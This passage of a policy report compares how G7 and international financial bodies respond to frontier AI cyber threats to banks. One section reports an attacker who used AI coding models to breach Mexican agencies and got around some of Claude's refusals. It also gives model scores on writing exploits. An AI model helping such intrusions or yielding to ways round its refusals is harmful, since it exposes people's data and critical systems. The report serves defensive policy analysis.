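Suppose one in 1,000 fully tested patches causes an outage at the invented bank, compared with one in 100 patches that staff test only briefly. Rushing all 100 patches each week would cause about one outage a week. Rushing only the 20 that fix the most dangerous flaws would cause about one every five weeks. The bank might accept that to fix those flaws on the day the patches arrive, but it would have little reason to accept the extra outages from rushing the other 80.

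An outage from a patch is also easier to manage than an attack. The bank can install the patch at night with engineers standing by, and go back to the old version if something fails. An attacker may choose the busiest day of the month and corrupt the backups first. Managers who fear blame for outages may still test for too long, because an outage is certain to annoy customers and an attack may never come. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group sensibly suggests that firms agree in advance how much disruption they will accept for a quick repair.

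In June, Google offered Japan's three largest banks CodeMender, an AI tool that finds software flaws and writes patches for them. It could save programmers a good deal of time, but a bank would still have to check that each patch works with its other software.

### What other G7 countries could use

The two countries give similar advice, but differ mainly in how they produced it and how specific it is. British authorities relied on rules that firms already had to follow and left much of the detail to an industry group. The Japanese agency worked out its measures with banks, suppliers and AI developers, and gave a rough timetable. It was also more careful about the evidence, repeating in its request the AI Security Institute's caution that nobody has established whether frontier models can break into well-defended systems. The British authorities left this caution out of their statement.

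In June, Katayama said Japan was responding about as quickly as the United States, while Europe "still appears to be hesitating", according to the Financial Services Agency's transcript. That is unfair to Britain, which issued its statement a week before Japan's request, although she may have meant the EU. How quickly a country issues advice is also a poor measure of its response, and neither Britain's nor Japan's advice included a public measure of whether banks were patching faster.

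The criteria for ranking flaws would be the easiest for the G7 to share. The FCA's list includes how easily someone could exploit a flaw, whether it can be combined with others, what else protects the system and which services would suffer. A bank in Milan or Toronto could use the same list without a change in the law. The G7 could also jointly ask large suppliers how many customers they can patch at once. Cloud and software companies that serve banks in several of these countries would find a joint request harder to ignore than separate ones.

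Rules for voluntary shutdowns need international agreement more than anything else in the Japanese request. The agency asked each institution to set its own criteria, but if a large bank in Tokyo switches off its payment systems as a precaution, banks in London and New York have to wait for their money. Those banks would at least benefit from knowing in advance what might lead a foreign bank to shut down its systems.

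If the G7 published common criteria in too much detail, attackers would learn which flaws banks were likely to fix last. The G7 could reduce this risk by publishing only the general factors and sharing exact thresholds only with supervisors and banks. Even then, banks that ranked flaws in the same way might all call the same supplier in the same week, so suppliers might have reason to serve the most important payment systems first.

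National authorities would still have to handle enforcement, since a G7 text gives supervisors no new powers. Governments' own powers also differ. A new Japanese law, taking effect in stages in 2026 and 2027, lets the government intervene in networks to prevent serious cyberattacks, according to *Securing Japan from Online Attacks* in Communications of the ACM. Another G7 government would need its own legal basis to do the same.

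Banks in different countries may also face different limits on which AI tools they can use. Katayama said that Japan's financial sector had been very concerned about source code being transferred abroad. She welcomed CodeMender partly because Google has data centres in Japan, so the code would not have to leave the country. A shared best practice of checking code with a particular foreign service might therefore be unusable in some countries.

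## What the Financial Stability Board and other international bodies have done

Since May 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the Bank for International Settlements, the IMF, and groups of cybersecurity agencies and digital ministers have published work on frontier AI and cyberattacks. Much of it overlaps with what the G7 ministers announced for the Cyber Expert Group. International bodies mostly have to persuade national authorities to act, whereas British and Japanese authorities could act quickly because they were advising firms they already supervised.

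### The Financial Stability Board's letters to the G20

Andrew Bailey, the FSB's chair, wrote to the G20 finance ministers and central bank governors in a letter dated 28 August. The FSB published it on 31 August, the day the ministers began a two-day meeting in Asheville, North Carolina.

Journalists, including Seers writing for Reuters, took "most immediate concern" to mean that Bailey ranked AI-related cyber risk above every other threat to the financial system. The press release from the FSB (2026) can be read more narrowly. The phrase directly follows a sentence about frontier models, so Bailey may have meant only that cyber risk is the most urgent of the problems those models cause. He also warned about government debt markets, private credit and the growing use of borrowed money to buy shares.

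*Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Bailey as writing that frontier AI may change the "speed, scale and economics of cyber risk". The economics matter because attackers who have to pay skilled people will choose a few rich targets, but if an attack costs very little, small banks and obscure suppliers become worth attacking too.

His other reason was that the financial system depends on a few technology providers, so an attack on one could damage confidence in many firms at once. Martin compares this with a worst case in Britain's National Risk Register, in which attackers overwrite the data the financial system runs on. Restoring the systems could take years, and customers who no longer trusted their account balances might withdraw their money.

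In the letter, Bailey also described some of the same companies as a financial risk. He pointed to the growing investments that AI companies and large cloud providers make in each other, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026). A serious attack on a cloud provider could therefore both interrupt banks' services and cause losses for investors who had borrowed to buy technology shares.

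Bailey asked financial firms and their technology providers to manage vulnerabilities better and to be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal". This means rebuilding them on empty machines, in case attackers have corrupted the operating system as well as the data. It is harder than loading a backup because firms also need clean copies of their software and settings. He also warned that faster patching could cause problems if firms did not adapt their testing.

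Bailey's request to governments went further than the Paris communiqué, which gave AI developers no role. He wanted countries to support the safe release and deployment of models "as a priority", and noted that many had no safeguards for this. But The Next Web's *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system* points out that finance ministers often do not control AI policy and that the FSB cannot compel anyone to act.

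The warning was based more on what models could do than on damage already done. When the letter came out, companies such as Microsoft were issuing more patches, but according to Martin, nobody had yet seen the newly disclosed flaws being widely exploited.

In August, the FSB was looking at what it could do within its mandate, including how financial firms could safely use frontier models for defence. On 12 October, ahead of the G20 ministers' meeting in Bangkok, it published another letter from Bailey (FSB, 2026). The October press release, reprinted in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026), lists AI among the risks to the financial system but does not mention cyberattacks or announce any measures on releasing models or on bare-metal recovery.

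The FSB has announced a final set of practices for responsible AI adoption. *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (Lai, 2026) reports that there are 12, meant to help financial institutions benefit from AI while managing its risks. They appear to be voluntary, based on the description of the draft in Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*. In the draft, the FSB noted that firms already use AI to detect threats and find vulnerabilities. However, advice on adopting AI does little to help a bank whose main problem is an attacker's AI. The FSB expects safe adoption to stay on its agenda next year.

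### The Bank for International Settlements paper

*When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of what supervisors have done. The Financial Stability Institute published it in September. The institute is part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation in Basel that serves central banks. The paper presents the personal views of Crisanto, Currat and Yong, so it does not set a new standard for banks.

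The paper reviews published evidence on attacks and model tests, then compares the responses of financial authorities in 11 jurisdictions. It includes no new model tests or surveys of banks. Several of its figures come from companies that sell AI or security products, which may have an interest in making the threat look large or their own work look effective.

One of these sources is Anthropic's study of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, before Mythos. Anthropic rated 33% of the accounts as medium or high risk in the first six months and 56% in the next six. This suggests AI was helping less skilled criminals attempt more serious attacks. But the study covers only accounts Anthropic caught, so better detection could explain part of the rise.

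The paper also describes an attack on nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. One person used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to steal more than 150 gigabytes of data on up to 195 million people. That is more than Mexico's population, so the count presumably includes duplicate or old records. Claude refused some requests, but the attacker got around the refusals. Standard measures such as patching and changing passwords could have dealt with many of the flaws involved. The case shows that attackers did not need a model like Mythos to do great damage to badly maintained systems.

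The authors also report results from ExploitGym, a test in which a model receives evidence of a real flaw and has to write a working exploit for it:

| Model | Working exploits out of 898 |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 |

Mythos succeeded about ten times as often as Opus 4.6 but still failed on more than four-fifths of the flaws. An attacker who can choose among thousands of flaws may not mind that failure rate. One estimate in the paper is that a complete attack costs $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview and as little as $50 to $100 with the Chinese model DeepSeek, though a cheaper model may fail more often. The paper also cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open models were about four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Anyone can run an open model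 without the developer's safeguards, so defenders may not have long to prepare.

Many organisations were already patching slowly. Unpatched flaws accounted for 31% of breaches in data from Verizon, a telecommunications company, making them the most common way into victims' systems for the first time. Stolen login details accounted for 13%. In 2025, organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws that the US cybersecurity agency considered critical, down from 38% a year earlier.

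The paper's boldest claim is that the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it has shrunk "from weeks to minutes". It gives no measurement for this, and its conclusion says more cautiously that the period "may be measured in hours".

### How supervisors responded

Crisanto and colleagues found that financial authorities were converging on a similar approach. They generally kept their existing rules on cybersecurity and operational resilience, and told firms to apply them faster. They wanted boards to make decisions sooner, banks to patch more quickly, and everyone to prepare for attacks that succeed. They also adjusted their expectations to each firm's size and complexity.

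Their methods differed more than their advice:

- **Germany's BaFin** created a division for short, targeted IT inspections, which take much less time than full reviews.
- **The European Central Bank** asked banks to look for even minor vulnerabilities with the AI tools they already had.
- **The Hong Kong Monetary Authority** told banks to check whether their defences would hold if attacks came at machine speed. It also set up a task force to share intelligence and began work on a new testing framework.
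- **Australia's bank supervisor, APRA**, encouraged organisations with early access to frontier models to share what they learned with others.

APRA also warned of a "sovereign access" risk, meaning that a foreign government's decision could cut a bank off from an AI service it relies on. APRA published the speech on 24 June, twelve days after the US export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. None of the seven questions for banks in the Cyber Expert Group's 2025 statement covered this risk.

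A US presidential order set up the Gold Eagle clearing house to coordinate how critical infrastructure operators find, confirm and patch vulnerabilities. The order also gave eligible operators, including banks, more access to the government's security tools. The clearing house is closer to a channel for urgent findings than anything the Cyber Expert Group has published, but it is a national scheme.

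The convergence is real but may look stronger than it is, because the comparison covers authorities chosen for having said or done something about frontier AI. It consists mostly of letters, speeches, task forces and guidance. These show what supervisors asked for, but the comparison gives no figures on whether banks then patched faster.

The paper recommends applying existing international standards more urgently, especially those of the FSB, the Basel Committee (which sets standards for bank supervision) and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors. Banks should map their critical suppliers, test with them, and secure contractual rights to information and a workable way to leave. Supervisors should invest in their own expertise. For AI agents, the paper recommends activity logs, limits on access, human approval of high-impact actions and a reliable way to stop the agent.

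This is sensible advice, but the Verizon figures suggest that urgency alone will not be enough. A bank that could not repair its critical flaws last year needs more staff, better tools or fewer old systems, and a supervisor may have to insist on them. The foundations listed in the paper's conclusion do not include the Cyber Expert Group's Fundamental Elements, although those guides cover much of the same ground.

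### The IMF and the European Systemic Risk Board

The IMF note *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (June 2026) uses the term "blast radius" for the damage one breach can do. Its main concern is that AI will increase this damage, because an automated attack can spread through shared software and providers before staff can respond.

The IMF note also calls for governments, companies and others to work together, partly because firms have limited private incentives to manage cyber risk well. This is a reason to involve finance ministries as well as bank supervisors, who usually have no authority over software makers and telecommunications companies.

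The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, has issued a warning about frontier models, according to Crisanto and colleagues. The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) acknowledges that there are few data on the models' real-world performance, but finds that the available evidence consistently shows they can discover large numbers of vulnerabilities, many of them serious.

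### The cybersecurity agencies

In its declaration of 27 May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) made AI one of four priorities, alongside quantum-resistant encryption, telecommunications and small businesses. The agencies wanted a "shared understanding" of the risks AI poses and of the attacks AI systems face. They thought international standards could help countries secure models in a common way. They also recommended "smart, efficient patching" that fixes the most critical flaws first.

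The declaration does not mention banks or the Cyber Expert Group, but it came three weeks before the G7 leaders encouraged dialogue between cybersecurity agencies and other G7 groups. The agencies planned to meet again in the autumn.

In a statement to business leaders on 22 June, the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies said they expected AI to transform both attack and defence within months. *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) lists the five steps they recommended: cutting unnecessary connections, patching faster, dealing with old systems, tightening control over who can log in, and rehearsing the response to an attack. The agencies also told organisations to assume that some breaches would occur and to concentrate on containing them quickly.

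Anyone can read their public advice, but the four G7 countries outside the Five Eyes cannot count on receiving the intelligence behind it.

### The digital ministers' possible high-level group

The G7 digital and technology ministers discussed frontier AI at an online meeting on 20 October, five days after the finance ministers met in Bangkok. France's minister for AI and digital affairs hosted the online meeting, and the OECD took part. The chair's statement covers cyberattacks, models that behave in unintended ways, and the misuse of AI to develop chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It also calls for G7 members to coordinate how they identify risks and incidents and share information about them.

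The ministers considered several ways to coordinate better, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, which draws on the Japanese government's translation. One was a dedicated high-level group to connect the G7's separate tracks, including when a serious and fast-moving problem affects several of them, but the ministers did not decide to create it.

A footnote in the statement lists four existing channels: the digital ministers' own working group, the Cybersecurity Working Group, the Cyber Expert Group and the Ise-Shima Cyber Group, which belongs to the foreign ministers' track. A new group could settle which of them should lead in a crisis, but without the authority to do so it would only add a fifth channel.

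### Who can do what

| Body | Members | Standards or guidance | Main expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Board | Authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, with outreach to about 70 more | International financial policies, which national authorities have to apply | How shocks spread through the financial system |
| G7 Cybersecurity Working Group | G7 cybersecurity agencies | Technical guidance | Software flaws and attacks |
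| Five Eyes agencies | Cybersecurity agencies of five countries | Advice to organisations | Software flaws, attacks and intelligence |
| G7 digital ministers | G7 governments and the EU | Political statements | AI policy |
| Cyber Expert Group | G7 finance ministries, central banks and supervisors | Non-binding guidance | Banks, payments and financial crises |

The BIS and the IMF also reach well beyond the G7. Their staff papers are advisory, but the Basel Committee, which the BIS hosts, writes standards that supervisors in many countries apply to banks.

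None of these bodies can order an AI company to do anything. The digital ministers have the clearest plan for dealing with developers. They want voluntary cooperation and have discussed safeguards for each stage of a model's development, including before release. They can also draw on the Hiroshima AI Process, in which developers report how they follow an international code of conduct. The latest round has 31 responses, up from 19 in the first. National governments have more influence. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute tests the models, and the US Commerce Department has restricted access to them.

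### Whether the bodies duplicate one another

Their advice overlaps. The five steps from the Five Eyes agencies in June added little to the British authorities' statement in May. The FSB and the BIS paper also call for faster repairs, stronger suppliers and better recovery plans.

The best argument for this repetition is that each body reaches different people. The Five Eyes agencies can address software makers and power companies that banks depend on but bank supervisors cannot instruct. The FSB reaches ministers in countries outside the G7, and the BIS paper may help supervisors who have no AI specialists. Banks that operate in several countries also benefit from getting the same advice in each one.

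This defence is weaker for studies of the threat. Publications from the BIS, the IMF and the European Systemic Risk Board already give general accounts of how frontier AI changes cyber risk, and the Cybersecurity Working Group is trying to develop a shared one. Few people will need the Cyber Expert Group's map of risks unless it goes further, for example by naming critical shared software.

Overlap could do real harm when countries share urgent warnings. If a French agency learned of an unpatched flaw in a program that banks use to send payments, it could tell its counterparts in the Cybersecurity Working Group while the Banque de France told the Cyber Expert Group. Each extra channel would make a leak more likely. But if each institution assumed the other had passed on the warning, a bank in Toronto might never receive it. The G7 could prevent this by agreeing in advance who sends and who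 receives such warnings.

### What only the Cyber Expert Group is placed to do

In that example, the cybersecurity agencies could judge how easily an attacker might use the flaw, but they would be less likely to know what would happen if banks in Paris, London and Tokyo all switched the program off on the same afternoon. Bank supervisors should know which payments would fail, and central banks could prepare to lend to banks that ran short of cash. Finance ministries could handle the political decisions and public statements.

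The Cyber Expert Group brings these authorities together across the G7, and they already hold joint crisis exercises. The FSB has many of the same members, but some are reportedly reluctant to discuss their cyber weaknesses there because China is also a member. Central banks can also talk privately in pairs, but getting seven countries to agree through separate calls is slow.

The group is therefore best placed to settle confidential financial questions. It could agree on which shared payment systems suppliers should repair first, how much warning one country's banks should give before shutting down a service, and when authorities should discourage banks from disconnecting from one another. It could do this without writing another general guide to patching.

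The G7 Cyber Expert Group would still need cybersecurity agencies and AI developers to tell it about flaws and models. It would also need a way to reach major financial centres outside the G7, such as Singapore, Hong Kong and Switzerland. The Bank of England could help with this, because it co-chairs the group and its governor, Andrew Bailey, chairs the FSB. Bailey could share general lessons with the FSB's wider membership while the group kept the details of unpatched flaws to itself.
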